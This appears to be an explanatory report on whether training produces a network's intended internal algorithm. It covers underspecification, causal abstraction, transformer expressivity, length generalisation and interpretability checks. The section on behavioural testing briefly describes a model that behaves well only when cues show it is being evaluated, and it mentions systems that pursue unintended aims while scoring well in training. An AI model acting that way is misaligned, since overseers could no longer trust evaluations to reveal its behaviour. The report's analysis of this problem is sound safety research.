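# Whether gradient descent produces the intended internal algorithm, and how interpretability can check it

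## What it means for a network to run the intended algorithm

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, which are set by training. The designers choose the training examples, the scoring method and the shape of the network, but they do not write the steps by which the trained network turns an input into an output. The *intended algorithm* is the procedure, including its intermediate steps, that the designers want the network to use. A *rival algorithm* is a different procedure that gives the same outputs on the training data, and there can be many of these. Finding out which algorithm training has produced requires looking inside the network, which is the work of mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024) describes this field as an attempt to specify a network's computation completely,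 if possible in a form as explicit as pseudocode.

The question has two origins. Machine learning engineers encountered it when models with excellent test scores behaved unpredictably in hospitals and other real-world settings. Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend, worried that a system might give the right answers during training while pursuing an unintended aim.

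### Weights, activations and gradient descent

A network receives an input as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. A typical layer multiplies the incoming numbers by its *weights* (numbers adjusted during training), adds up the products and applies a non-linear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The results are the layer's *activations*. Weights stay fixed once training ends, while activations change with the input.

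Write $f_\theta(x)$ for the output of a network with weights $\theta$ on input $x$. Training requires a *loss*, a number that measures how far the outputs lie from the desired ones. Over $N$ training examples, each an input $x_i$ with its correct answer $y_i$, the loss is an average:

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

*Gradient descent* starts from random weights, computes which small change would lower $L$ fastest, makes that change and repeats. Each step replaces $\theta$ with $\theta - \eta \nabla L(\theta)$, where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A *random seed* determines the starting weights and the order of the training examples.

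Most of the networks in this field are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts its input into tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. This vector is the *residual stream*, and every component of the network reads from it and adds to it. An *attention head* moves information between positions: for each token it computes how much to draw from the other tokens, then writes a weighted mixture of what it found there. An *MLP layer* (for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately and transforms what is already there. If $h_{\ell-1}$ is the stream before layer $\ell$, then

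$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

where $\mathrm{Attn}_\ell$ is the sum of the layer's heads and $h'_\ell$ is the stream after those heads have written to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out why this helps an investigator: the state at any layer is the input plus a sum of contributions from individual components. One can take out or exchange a single contribution and let the rest of the computation run.

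### Two rules that agree on the training data

Suppose the designers want a network that reads a string of round brackets and reports whether they nest properly. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) defines this rule and an alternative. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among the first $j$ symbols of a string of length $n$. The counting rule accepts the string if $o(n) = c(n)$. The nesting rule also requires $o(j) \ge c(j)$ at every position $j$, so that no closing bracket comes before the opening bracket it should close.

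| String | Equal counts | Properly nested |
|---|---|---|
| `(())` | yes | yes |
| `())` | no | no |
| `)(` | yes | no |

The string `)(` is a *separating input*, one on which the intended algorithm and a rival give different outputs. Li and colleagues built a training set of a million strings that contains no such input, because half the strings satisfy both rules and half satisfy neither. A network that counts and a network that checks nesting can both classify this set perfectly. The loss $L$ does not distinguish them, because it is a sum over training examples and none of those examples is `)(`. Changing the network's answer to `)(` while keeping its answers to the training strings leaves $L$ unchanged. A held-out test set drawn in the same way (*in-distribution*) does not help either, because it will also lack separating inputs.

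D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) gave this situation its usual name in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline, meaning the architecture, data, optimiser and evaluation together, is *underspecified* if it could return many predictors that perform about equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. If the pipeline responds only to that performance, it returns an arbitrary one of these predictors. They need not be equally likely, because the architecture, starting weights and step size all affect which one the pipeline returns. Those effects may be strong and even predictable, but the designers did not choose them with the intended algorithm in mind.

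D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this problem from a more familiar one, in which the training data conflict with the designers' purpose. Their example is a skin lesion classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous. The ink carried real information about the label, so a predictor that ignored it would have scored worse on the training data. In the bracket task, the intended rule scores perfectly, but training may still produce the counting rule. Counting is a *shortcut* here, meaning a rival rule that works on the training data but fails on inputs the designers also care about. If conflict were the only cause of failure, two predictors trained with the same recipe should share the same defects in use. D'Amour and colleagues instead found that changes as trivial as a new random seed left held-out scores the same but produced divergent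 results on *stress tests*, which are evaluations on specially designed inputs. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and prediction from health records.

### Function, algorithm and implementation

Two functions give different outputs for the string `)(`. A function here is only the pairing of inputs with outputs. The neuroscientist David Marr argued in 1982 that one can describe an information-processing system at three levels: what it computes, which steps and representations it uses, and how the physical machinery carries out those steps. For a network, these levels are the function, the algorithm and the implementation in weights.

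Different algorithms can compute the same function, such as "accept exactly the nested strings". One algorithm keeps a running depth, adding 1 at each opening bracket and subtracting 1 at each closing one, and rejects the string if the depth ever falls below zero or doesn't end at zero. Another repeatedly deletes adjacent pairs `()` until none remain, and accepts if nothing is left. On `(())`, the depth counter passes through 1, 2, 1, 0, while the deletion procedure reduces the string to `()` and then to nothing. The two algorithms give the same answer on every string, so no input can distinguish them by their outputs. A single algorithm can also have different implementations. Two networks could both keep a running depth, one along a single direction of the residual stream and the other spread over several attention heads.

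Different functions can fit the same training outputs, different algorithms can compute the same function, and different weights can implement the same algorithm. Better test inputs reduce only the uncertainty about the function. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) constructs two small networks, one whose units feed back into each other and one that passes signals in one direction only, and proves that they have identical input–output statistics at the moment when the output appears. No number of trials that set the input and read that output can tell them apart. A slightly noisy recording of one interior unit gives expected odds of 20 to 1 in favor of the correct network after about 17 trials.

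Which algorithm a network runs matters because nobody verifies a useful network on every input, and the finite versions of two equivalent algorithms fail on different inputs. It would matter little if someone had verified the function on every input and nobody would change the network. A network that keeps a running depth will fail when the depth exceeds the range it can represent. A network that deletes pairs, with one round per layer, will fail on strings that need more rounds than it has layers. Knowing the algorithm therefore helps us find errors. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) similarly argue in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* that questions about which computation a system implements are best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction.

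### The nesting check as a causal model

A claim such as "this network checks nesting" becomes testable once it names the intermediate steps. The usual form is a *high-level causal model*: a set of variables, each with its possible values, and for each variable a rule that computes it from others. The nesting check needs five kinds of variable:

- $S_j$, the $j$-th symbol: $+1$ for an opening bracket, $-1$ for a closing one
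- $D_j = D_{j-1} + S_j$, the depth after $j$ symbols, with $D_0 = 0$
- $E$, which is 1 if $D_n = 0$ and 0 otherwise
- $V$, which is 1 if $D_j < 0$ at any position and 0 otherwise
- $Y$, the output: accept if $E = 1$ and $V = 0$

The counting model is the nesting model without $V$, so $Y$ depends only on $E$. On `)(`, the depths are $-1$ and $0$, so $E = 1$ and $V = 1$. The nesting model rejects this string, and the counting model accepts it.

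Writing the algorithm this way lets us intervene on its variables. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding the value its usual causes would give it, and recomputes every variable that depends on it. For example, the nesting model normally accepts the string `()`, but rejects it if we set $V$ to 1.

Geiger and colleagues use interventions to define what it is for a network to implement an algorithm. The definition needs an *alignment map*, the rule by which some part or direction of the network's state stands for some variable of the algorithm. Call the network $\mathcal{N}$, the high-level model $\mathcal{H}$ and the map from network states to model states $\tau$, and let $\omega$ translate each intervention $i$ on the network into one on the model. The requirement is

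$$\tau\big(\mathrm{Run}(\mathcal{N}_i)\big) = \mathrm{Run}\big(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)$$

for every intervention in a stated family. One can intervene on the network, run it and translate the result, or translate the intervention first and run the model, and the two routes must end in the same place. Matching outputs on ordinary inputs is a much weaker demand, since it leaves the network's internal states alone.

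In their small worked example, the task is to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that both pairs match or both differ. The natural algorithm checks the first pair, checks the second pair, and compares the results. In a hand-built network for this task, one neuron computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and another computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2 - x_1)$. Both are zero when the inputs match, and exactly one is positive when they differ. The map therefore obtains the variable "the first pair matches" by checking whether the two neurons have equal values. In a network that had learned the task by gradient descent, no grouping of individual neurons gave a valid map. The algorithm became visible only after rotating the space of activations, because the relevant variables lay along directions that involved many neurons.

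How much recoding to allow is disputed. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit that checks the first pair and then computes the final answer directly from all four inputs, with no separate step for the second pair. A one-to-one recoding of its variables turns it into the three-check algorithm, because the second pair's verdict can be worked out from the first pair's verdict and the final answer. It is not obvious that such a circuit runs the three-check algorithm in any useful sense. Philosophers have raised this general worry since Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that, under loose enough standards, almost any physical system implements almost any computation. A claim that a network runs the intended algorithm is therefore incomplete without a statement of which maps are permitted. Much current work on language models permits only linear maps, such as rotations.

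Exact fits are also rare. If a network matches the nesting model on every string except one, it may be running the intended algorithm with a fault, or it may be correctly running a different algorithm with an exception built in. The strict definition implies the second description, but Geiger and colleagues see a case for the first when it is simpler and predicts more. A messier version of this problem occurs in language models. *Failure by Interference* traces errors on balanced brackets in models of 124 million to 7 billion parameters and finds many components that each push towards their own answer. Some push towards the correct bracket across a wide range of inputs, while others often push towards a wrong one, and an error occurs when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Such a model can therefore contain a sound procedure that does not determine its output.

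### Circuits, ablation and interchange

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components, together with the connections between them, that carries out a given behaviour. Finding a circuit shows where a computation happens but doesn't establish what is being computed. *Ablation* removes a component's contribution, or replaces it with an uninformative one such as its average over many inputs, to see what changes. An *interchange intervention*, which many papers call activation patching, runs the network on one input but replaces part of its internal state with the corresponding part from a run on another input.

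The bracket strings `()` and `)(` each have equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so $E = 1$ for both, but they differ in $V$. An interchange can test whether a certain direction in the residual stream holds $V$. The investigator runs the network on `()`, replaces the value along that direction with the value from a run on `)(`, and checks the answer. The nesting model predicts a switch from accept to reject. The counting model contains no $V$, and it passes only one result to the output, which is the same for both strings, so copying that result across would change nothing. Ablating the same direction could show that it matters to the output, but would reveal much less about what it represents. Investigators repeat such swaps over many pairs of inputs and score how often the prediction holds. An explanation is *faithful* if it describes the computation that the network performs,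 and not only its outputs.

### Four meanings of "stable"

Finding the intended algorithm once, in one network, does not show that it will be there next time. *Stability* means that the same algorithm persists through a specified change, and four changes matter in practice.

The random seed used in training may affect how a network implements an algorithm. He and colleagues examined 30 small recurrent networks that report, with 100% accuracy, whether the number of ones so far in a sequence is odd or even. For each network, they searched for the smallest set of internal units that transfers the odd-or-even value more than 90% of the time when swapped between two runs. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four. This is good evidence that the implementation varies with the seed, but weaker evidence that the algorithm does, since networks may follow the same steps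 whether the value occupies two units or three.

A network can also reorganise itself during training after its scores have levelled off. He et al. measured how many attention heads in one language model carry the answer in sentences like "Mary and John went out, and John gave a drink to", where the model should supply "Mary". With a threshold of 95%, the number went from two to three and back to two over the second half of training, while accuracy held steady. But a count based on a threshold can change when the underlying quantity moves only slightly, so this result doesn't show a change of algorithm either.

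*Fine-tuning*, further training of a finished network on new data, means that each release raises again the question of whether the network runs the intended algorithm. Barez and colleagues warn that when developers update a deployed model, earlier evaluations describe a version no longer in use, and that the mechanism behind a behaviour can change even when the measured behaviour does not.

The remaining change is to the inputs, with the weights held fixed. A network can use different procedures on different inputs. Li and colleagues trained 270 bracket classifiers, and some that were almost perfect on ordinary strings classified separating strings by their first symbol alone. Inputs drawn from a different distribution than the training data are called *out-of-distribution*. An important special case is *length generalisation*, which means correct behaviour on inputs longer than any seen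 in training.

A network can be stable in one of these respects and not in another. For example, training might produce the nesting check with every seed, but brief fine-tuning might then replace it in all of the networks.

### Why passing behavioural tests is not enough

A behavioural test can refute a claim about the algorithm. For example, a network that accepts `)(` does not check nesting, at least on that string. But rejecting `)(` is evidence against only one named rival, and the network may still follow another. One such rule is "accept if the counts are equal and the first symbol is an opening bracket". It agrees with the nesting rule on every string in the training set that Li and colleagues built, and it correctly rejects `)(`, but it wrongly accepts `())(`, where the second closing bracket has no opening bracket to match. A tester who had not thought of this rule would have no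 particular reason to try that string. Testers could still catch the fault by enumerating short bracket strings, but they cannot enumerate paragraphs of English.

High scores can come from the wrong procedure in practice too. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) compares a model that had a schema, a description of the available data fields, with a baseline that lacked both the schema and the intended algorithm. The baseline still reached 93.5% accuracy on field names. The two models differed by 5 percentage points on standard accuracy tests and by 17 points on tests of their internal mechanisms, where the model with the schema passed 76% and the baseline 59%. The wider gap supports testing internal mechanisms, but these tests were far from conclusive, since a model known to lack the algorithm still passed 59% of them.

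Behavioural tests are harder to interpret when a system can recognise them. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that if a model's behaviour depends on cues that distinguish evaluation from ordinary use, a finite set of behavioural results can be consistent with several hypotheses about what the model is aligned to. More tests of the same kind cannot distinguish between those hypotheses, since all of them predict good behaviour whenever the cues are present. This is another case of underspecification, but here the inputs that would separate the hypotheses are situations that do not look like tests, and an evaluator may be unable to produce them.

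Behavioural testing is still necessary. *Position* (2026), which argues for more behavioural tests of AI systems, treats behavioural and mechanistic work as complementary in Marr's sense. Behavioural tests identify a pattern worth explaining, and mechanistic work investigates how the system produces it. Barez and colleagues add a practical reason for behavioural tests, which is that they require only running the model and comparing answers. Analysing internal mechanisms takes far more computation and researcher time, and it often captures only some of the pathways that produce a behaviour.

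## Predict whether training can find the algorithm

An investigator can rule out some algorithms before training begins, because a network cannot learn an algorithm that no setting of its weights can implement. *Expressivity* is whether some setting of the weights makes the architecture run the intended algorithm, and it is the first thing to check. *Learnability* is whether gradient descent finds such a setting using only the available data. Theorists have worked mostly on expressivity, and many of their predictions about trained networks are wrong because training does not always find an algorithm that the architecture can express.

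### What a fixed number of layers can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, and each layer processes all positions at once, so a longer input adds parallel work but no consecutive steps. The running-depth procedure for brackets, taken literally, needs one consecutive step per symbol, so a 12-layer transformer cannot follow it through a thousand symbols before answering.

Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with circuits. The class $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with a number of gates that grows only polynomially with the input length. The gates are AND, OR, NOT and threshold gates. A threshold gate outputs 1 when a weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a set value. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reviews several proofs that transformers can solve only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$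 as long as their numerical precision grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

Some easily stated tasks probably lie outside that class, such as tracking the order of five objects through a long series of shuffles, or finding the truth value of a deeply nested formula built from AND, OR and NOT. Both are among the hardest problems in $\mathsf{NC}^1$, the class for circuits whose depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. A fixed-depth solution to either would make the two classes equal. Few people expect them to be equal, but nobody has ruled it out, so these tasks have not been proved impossible at fixed depth.

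A transformer can sometimes get the result of a many-step procedure without taking each step in turn. Consider *parity*, the task of reporting whether a string of bits contains an odd number of 1s. A *finite automaton*, which has a fixed set of states and updates its state as it reads each symbol, can do this with two states, "even" and "odd". Each symbol acts as a function on the states, with 1 swapping them and 0 leaving them unchanged. Combining neighbouring functions in pairs, then combining the results in pairs, and so on, takes ten rounds for a thousand symbols. Bingbin Liu and colleagues showed in 2022 that shallow transformers can simulate automata by reorganising the computation in ways like this, which they called shortcuts.

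The paper uses "shortcut" in a different sense from this report. The pairwise method is correct as long as the network has enough layers to run it, and $L$ rounds cover $2^L$ symbols. It is a shortcut in this report's sense only if the designers also care about longer inputs. Designers who describe the intended algorithm as a loop over symbols may therefore be asking for something the network cannot run. An investigator who then looks for a state that changes symbol by symbol may not find one, even if the network computes the right function.

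### Programs that a transformer can run

It helps to write the intended algorithm in a language whose operations a transformer can perform. Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav designed RASP for this purpose in 2021. Some RASP operations select positions and average the values there, as an attention head does, while others work on one position at a time, as an MLP layer does. Later work extracts RASP programs from trained networks.

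C-RASP, where the C stands for counting, is a narrower relative about which theorists can prove more. It has one way of moving information between positions: at each position it counts how many positions so far satisfy some condition, written `#[condition]`. The *majority* task, applied to brackets, asks whether a string has more opening than closing ones, and takes one line:

```
accept := #[(] - #[)] > 0
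```

An attention head can do the counting by attending equally to every position so far, which gives the fraction of positions that hold an opening bracket. Comparing two fractions gives the same result as comparing two counts, so the head doesn't have to compute the exact counts.

Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, give a C-RASP program for brackets nested at most four deep. Without the depth limit it becomes a program for the nesting check:

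```
ok     := #[(] - #[)] >= 0
nested := #[not ok] = 0
equal  := #[(] = #[)]
accept := nested and equal
```

The variable `ok` is true wherever the depth is not negative, and `nested` is true if `ok` was never false. `equal` corresponds to the variable $E$ in the causal model, and `nested` to the negation of $V$. Because `nested` counts something that depends on another count, the program has depth two and corresponds to a transformer with two layers. The rival counting rule needs only the line for `equal`, which has depth one, so in this language it is simpler than the intended algorithm.

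In 2024 Hattie Zhou and colleagues conjectured that transformers generalise to longer inputs on exactly those tasks that have a short program in RASP-L, another variant of RASP. The idea is that a short program cannot refer separately to each position, so it must work the same way at length 300 as at length 30. In 2025 Xinting Huang and colleagues proved a version of this for an idealised learner, with C-RASP in place of RASP-L. The learner is given every string up to length $n$. It chooses among transformers whose use of position is local and the same everywhere in the string, and picks one that fits perfectly while keeping a measure of complexity low. If the task has a C-RASP program, the chosen transformer is also correct on longer strings once $n$ is large enough. The theorem does not specify how large $n$ must be, and it does not model gradient descent.

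### How the forecasts compare with trained networks

Altabaa and colleagues checked C-RASP and six other theories against small transformers trained from scratch. To measure length generalisation, they trained on inputs of size 8 to 32 and tested on sizes up to 256. They combined three model sizes with nine positional encodings (ways of giving the network each token's position) and trained each of the 27 configurations with five random seeds. They counted a task as solved if at least one network kept its accuracy, corrected for guessing, above 90% at every size.

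| Task | Has a C-RASP program | Learned when test and training lengths match | Generalised to longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |
| Parity | no | no | no |
| Nesting, at most four deep | yes | yes | no |
| Nesting, any depth | yes | only up to length 64 | yes, in 1 run of 135 |
| Lookup: what followed this token last time? | no | yes | yes, in 5 of 27 configurations |

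C-RASP had the best record of the seven theories, with 13 of 16 predictions correct for length generalisation and 16 of 19 for learning at matched lengths. Predicting that every task is hard would have been correct for 10 and 11 tasks, respectively, so C-RASP's advantage was modest. It predicted failure to generalise more reliably than success. Transformers failed to generalise on eight of the nine tasks that lack a C-RASP program, and succeeded on five of the seven that have one.

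C-RASP is too weak to express lookup compactly because it can only average over everything so far, whereas real attention heads can weight tokens by their content. Altabaa and colleagues prove that for some lookup tasks a C-RASP program must grow exponentially, although a single ordinary attention head solves them efficiently. When a task depends on lookup, the absence of a short C-RASP program is therefore only weak evidence that training will fail to find the algorithm.

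The nesting task shows the opposite failure. A four-line program exists, but training found a solution that worked at all tested lengths in only one of 135 runs. The bracket classifiers of Li and colleagues may have been easier to train, because they gave a single accept-or-reject verdict, while these networks had to report at every position which symbols could legally come next. Still, the result shows that the existence of a short program does not guarantee that training will find it.

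### Why transformers struggle to learn parity

Parity is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$, and in 2022 David Chiang and Peter Cholak hand-built transformers that compute it exactly. Standard training nonetheless fails. In experiments by Altabaa and colleagues, networks trained on 65,536 samples of eight-bit strings reached only 49.7% to 59.1% accuracy on their own training data. There are only 256 such strings, so the networks failed even to memorise the answers. The recurrent networks in He and colleagues' study learned parity perfectly, which suggests that the difficulty comes from the combination of task and architecture.

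Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin proposed an explanation in 2024 based on *average sensitivity*. For a function $f$ on strings of $n$ bits, it is the expected number of single-bit changes that would alter the output:

$$s(f) = \mathbb{E}_x\big[\,|\{\,i : f(x) \neq f(x^{\oplus i})\,\}|\,\big]$$

where $x^{\oplus i}$ is $x$ with bit $i$ flipped and $x$ is uniformly random. For parity every flip changes the answer, so $s(f) = n$. For majority a flip matters only when the vote is nearly tied, and $s(f)$ grows like $\sqrt{n}$.

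When an attention head averages over $n$ positions, flipping one bit changes its output by about $1/n$. To compute parity, the rest of the network has to turn each of these tiny changes into the opposite answer, which requires weights so finely balanced that a small disturbance would ruin them. Hahn and Rofin proved that high sensitivity to single bits makes the good solutions sharp and isolated in weight space, so gradient descent is unlikely to find them. Altabaa and colleagues suspect that this account comes closest to explaining the failure, although it covers only functions of random bits. C-RASP also correctly predicts failure on parity, because no C-RASP program can express the task, but this does not explain why networks fail to fit 256 examples.

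### How long the training strings must be

Even where the idealised learner succeeds eventually, a designer needs to know how long the training inputs should be. Yang and colleagues study this through *length complexity*. Take all pairs of programs of size at most $c$ that compute different functions. For each pair, find the shortest separating input. The length complexity is the largest of these lengths:

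$$f(c) = \max_{\substack{|P|,\,|Q| \,\le\, c \\ P \not\equiv Q}} \; \min\{\,|w| : P(w) \neq Q(w)\,\}$$

The counting rule and the nesting check differ on `)(`, which has length 2. The nesting check and the version limited to four levels first differ on five opening brackets followed by five closing ones, so a network that fits every string up to length 9 could be following either rule. If a learner knows the size limit $c$ and has seen every string up to length $f(c)$, only one function remains possible.

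Yang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can compute an upper bound on $f(c)$ for C-RASP programs of depth two or more. With such an algorithm, one could decide whether two programs are equivalent by running both on every string up to the bound. For any polynomial equation in whole numbers, one can write a C-RASP program that accepts only strings whose symbol counts solve the equation, and accepts at least one string for each solution. Checking whether that program is equivalent to one that rejects every string would therefore show whether the equation has a solution. This is Hilbert's tenth problem, which Yuri Matiyasevich proved no algorithm can solve in general.

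So no procedure can take the size of an intended program and return a training length that is guaranteed to be enough. This holds even if the learner sees every string up to the chosen length and optimises perfectly, so it also applies to ordinary training. But the result covers the worst case, and the worst programs encode equations that no designer would want a network to learn. For programs of depth one, Thomas Chen and colleagues had found a bound in 2025. When the learner considers only such programs, learning majority requires strings no longer than roughly the square of the largest constant in them.

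The theorem also assumes that precision inside the attention heads can grow with the input. For fixed precision, which real chips have, Yang and colleagues derive a computable bound that grows exponentially with program size, and they show that a much smaller bound is impossible in general. For example, the number in the rule "at least 1,000,000 opening brackets" has only seven digits, but the shortest string that separates this rule from "at least 999,999" has 999,999 symbols.

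Length also trades off against the number of examples. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, analyse fixed-precision transformers without positional encodings that learn from $N$ random strings of up to $K$ symbols. Their learner, Guess & Check, draws weights at random until a network fits the training data perfectly. For two given networks there is a length $C$ such that if they agree on all strings up to $C$, they agree everywhere. With an alphabet of $s$ symbols, the error on longer strings is, with high probability, at most

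$$\frac{\rho B}{N \cdot a_C(K)}, \qquad a_C(K) = \Pr\big[\mathrm{Bin}(K, 1/s) \ge C\big]$$

Here $\rho = s/(s-1)$, and $B$ depends on the sizes of the networks and the confidence required. The binomial probability arises because the comparison between two networks passes through at most $C$ stages and never goes back. Each new symbol has at least a $1/s$ chance of moving the comparison forward. A training string carries information about long inputs only if it brings the comparison to its last stage.

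Suppose $s = 2$ and $C = 10$. Only one string in 1,024 is sure to reach the end at $K = 10$, compared with at least 59% at $K = 20$. Doubling the length $K$ cuts the number of strings needed by a factor of about 600 and the total number of symbols by a factor of about 300. Once most strings reach the end, adding more examples helps more than making them longer.

Henry and colleagues found the same pattern with ordinary gradient-based training. In one task the network had to report whether all 15 letters of an alphabet had appeared, and longer training strings substantially reduced the number of examples it needed to succeed on strings five times as long. They kept only runs that fitted the training data perfectly, so their results leave out failures like those on parity. The constants in the bound are far too large to give a usable number for a real network, so the practical advice is just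 to check that a good share of the training strings are long enough to show the behaviour.

### When the network writes out its steps

A language model can produce intermediate tokens, called a chain of thought, before its answer. Each token becomes input to the next pass through the layers, so the model can perform more steps in sequence. With suitable weights and enough tokens, a transformer can simulate any computer program. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues, 2026) examines whether a transformer can learn to do this in a way that generalizes to longer problems.

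A C-RASP program cannot decide parity in a single pass, but it can, at least in principle, do so by writing out intermediate steps. On the input 1101, the program writes "even, odd, even, odd", stopping when it has written one more token than there are 1s, and then copies the last token as its answer. Each step requires only counting and looking at the previous token, both of which C-RASP can do.

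Kraus and colleagues prove a less encouraging general result. If C-RASP, with some local information about position, can generate every step of the trace, then the whole problem is in $\mathsf{TC}^0$. For a problem outside that class, Huang's idealised learner must fail to generalise at infinitely many training lengths if the schedule of test lengths is demanding enough. This holds for a finite vocabulary and standard positional encodings. It does not rule out a network that generalises to, say, twice its training length.

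One way around the limit is to let the vocabulary grow. Kraus and colleagues give each memory cell its own label, a *signpost token*, and have the trace record changes in value, so the network can recover the current value by counting. With these two techniques, an extended version of the idealised learner can learn to simulate any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Transformers they trained from scratch with a chain of thought did not generalise to longer instances of parity, Boolean formulas or permutations, but the new formats helped. Parity has a C-RASP trace, so the failure on parity must have a cause other than the $\mathsf{TC}^0$ limit.

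*On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (Wei, 2026) applies the limit to language. If phrases can nest to any depth, deciding whether a sentence such as "both true and it is not the case that false" is true is as hard as evaluating Boolean formulas. Wei concludes that a pure transformer cannot learn to interpret nested sentences in general. This follows only if $\mathsf{TC}^0$ and $\mathsf{NC}^1$ differ, the idealised learner is a fair model of training, and nesting is unlimited. The benchmarks Wei discusses stop at twelve levels, and the theorem does not rule out success at that depth.

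### How much of weight space solves the task

C-RASP gives a yes-or-no answer about whether a suitable program exists. Zhu and Chiang (2026), in *Exact-Solution Volume and Length Generalization in Transformers*, measure how much room the solutions occupy. Let a network have $D$ weights, each between $-B$ and $B$, and let $S_n$ be the set of weight settings that give the right answer on every input of length $n$. The *normalised exact-solution volume* is

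$$V_B(n) = \frac{\mathrm{vol}\big(S_n \cap [-B,B]^D\big)}{(2B)^D}$$

which is the chance that weights drawn uniformly from this region solve the task at length $n$. How quickly it shrinks as $n$ grows should indicate how hard it is to find weights that keep working on longer inputs.

Zhu and Chiang derived this rate for several combinations of task and single-layer transformer, then trained each transformer on inputs of length up to 51 and tested it at length 511. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy.

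| Task | Position information | Volume as $n$ grows | Accuracy at length 511 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report the first symbol | $j$ and $j^2$ | constant | 100% |
| Report the first symbol | sine and cosine of $j$ | 0 | 55% |
| Majority | none | $1/(n \log n)$ | 83% |
| Majority | sine and cosine of $j$ | $1/(n^3 \log n)$ | 88% |
| Report the symbol at a given index | $j$ and $j^2$ | $1/n^3$ | 60% |
| Report the symbol at a given index | $j$ and $j^2$, modified attention | $1/n$ | 85% |

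For majority, the network must place its decision boundary between two vote counts that differ by one, and the gap between the corresponding fractions narrows as $n$ grows. For parity, the answer must change each time the count increases by one. A network with $h$ hidden units cannot change its answer that many times once $n$ exceeds $h+1$, so the volume is exactly zero.

The index task gives the most informative comparison. For every index $k$, the attention score must peak at position $k$. Small errors in the weights shift the peak by amounts that grow with $k$ and with $k^2$, so one combination of weights must be accurate to about $1/n$ and another to about $1/n^2$. Zhu and Chiang changed the attention formula so that the $k^2$ error stopped growing, and accuracy rose from 60% to 85% with the same training batches and starting weights. This change came from the volume calculation, and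 its success is better evidence for the approach than the ranking of four tasks.

Majority is an exception, because the trained networks did slightly better with sine and cosine encodings even though adding them shrinks its volume considerably. Gradient descent does not sample weights uniformly, and Zhu and Chiang acknowledge that the starting weights and the optimiser can concentrate training in particular parts of weight space. Their proofs also cover only one layer with one attention head, and leave out the residual connections that real transformers have.

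### Does gradient descent favour simple programs?

Volume is also central to a broader argument that deep learning is, in effect, a search for simple programs. The ideal is Solomonoff induction, a theory of prediction from the 1960s that gives a program of $\ell$ bits a prior weight of about $2^{-\ell}$, so the shortest programs that fit the data count most. It can't be computed, but on this view gradient descent does something similar. If so, designers could expect training to find the intended algorithm whenever it is the simplest one that fits the data.

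The argument assumes that simple programs take up more of weight space. Suppose each weight has $b$ bits and a program fixes only $d$ of the weights. If the other weights can take any value, the program occupies a share $2^{-bd}$ of all settings, the same form as Solomonoff's weighting. This overestimates the share, because the other weights can't take values that change the result. Henry and colleagues prove a more careful version for Guess & Check, in which a large network needs fewer examples when a small network could compute the target. In their experiments, too, the size of the target mattered more than the size of the learner.

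The prediction also depends on gradient descent ending up in large regions more often than in small ones. Guess & Check favors large regions by construction, but Henry and colleagues call the method an imperfect proxy for part of what gradient descent does. In the majority result, training did not end up where volume would predict.

Training may also favour simple programs because of *weight decay*, which many training recipes include. Weight decay has roughly the effect of adding a penalty $\lambda\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ to the loss, so it favours small weights. If simple programs need smaller weights than complicated ones, training will drift towards them even after it has fitted the data. In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported behaviour of this kind in a small transformer, which memorised its training examples of modular addition and only much later began to answer unseen ones correctly.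 However, the algorithm with the smaller weight norm need not be the shorter program.

Finally, the intended algorithm must be simpler than its rivals. This is plausible when the rival is a lookup table. Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed in 2017 that image classifiers can memorise random labels. The same networks generalise when the labels are real, so something other than limited capacity must keep them from memorising. But designers often worry about rivals that are simpler than the intended algorithm. The counting rule, for example, is one line of the nesting program, so a preference for short programs would favour the wrong rule if no training input separated the two.

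The main objection is that what counts as "simple" depends on how it is measured. Solomonoff's theory measures a program's length in a chosen programming language. Changing the language changes every length by at most a constant, which is harmless with unlimited data, but the constant can easily determine which of two short programs is shorter. Parity is a one-line program in Python but has no volume in a narrow one-layer transformer. Reporting the first symbol of a string has constant volume under one positional encoding and none under another. Hyperparameters, the settings chosen before training, also matter, since depth and weight decay affect which rule a bracket classifier learns.

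Fixing the architecture and the training recipe also fixes the measure of simplicity, which one can then estimate by C-RASP length or by volume. This makes the simplicity argument testable but no longer reassuring, because an algorithm that is simple for a given transformer may not be one its designers would call simple, let alone the one they intended.

### What a practitioner can forecast

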